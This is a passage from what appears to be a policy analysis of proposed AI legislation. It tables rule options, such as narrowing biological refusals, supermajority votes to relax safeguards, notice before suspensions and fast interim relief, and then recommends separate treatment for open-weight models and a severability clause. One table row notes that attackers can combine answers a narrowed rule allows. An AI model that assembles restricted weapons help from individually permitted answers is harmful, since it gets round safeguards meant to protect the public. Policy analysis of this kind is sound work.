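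| Limit biological refusals to detailed help with weapons | A court finds that the rule suppresses too much speech | Attackers can combine answers that the rule allows |
| Require four of five votes to relax a safeguard | A president changes the rules by firing members | The agency is slow to drop outdated conditions |
| Give notice and unclassified evidence before a suspension, except in emergencies | A court finds a breach of due process | The model stays in use for some days longer |
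| Require a judge to rule on interim relief within two weeks | An unlawful suspension outlasts the model's useful life | Judges have little time to understand technical evidence |

The rules on notice and quick appeals are the most worthwhile, because they add only days or weeks and leave the safeguards as strict as before. Making the government go to court over weights would weaken the safeguards most, because nobody can recall a published model. Congress could reduce that risk by putting open-weight models in a separate part of the law, with a permit requirement as the main rule and the court procedure as a fallback. It should also state that the rest of the law stands if a court strikes down either provision, so that losing a case over weights would not end the conditions on paid services.
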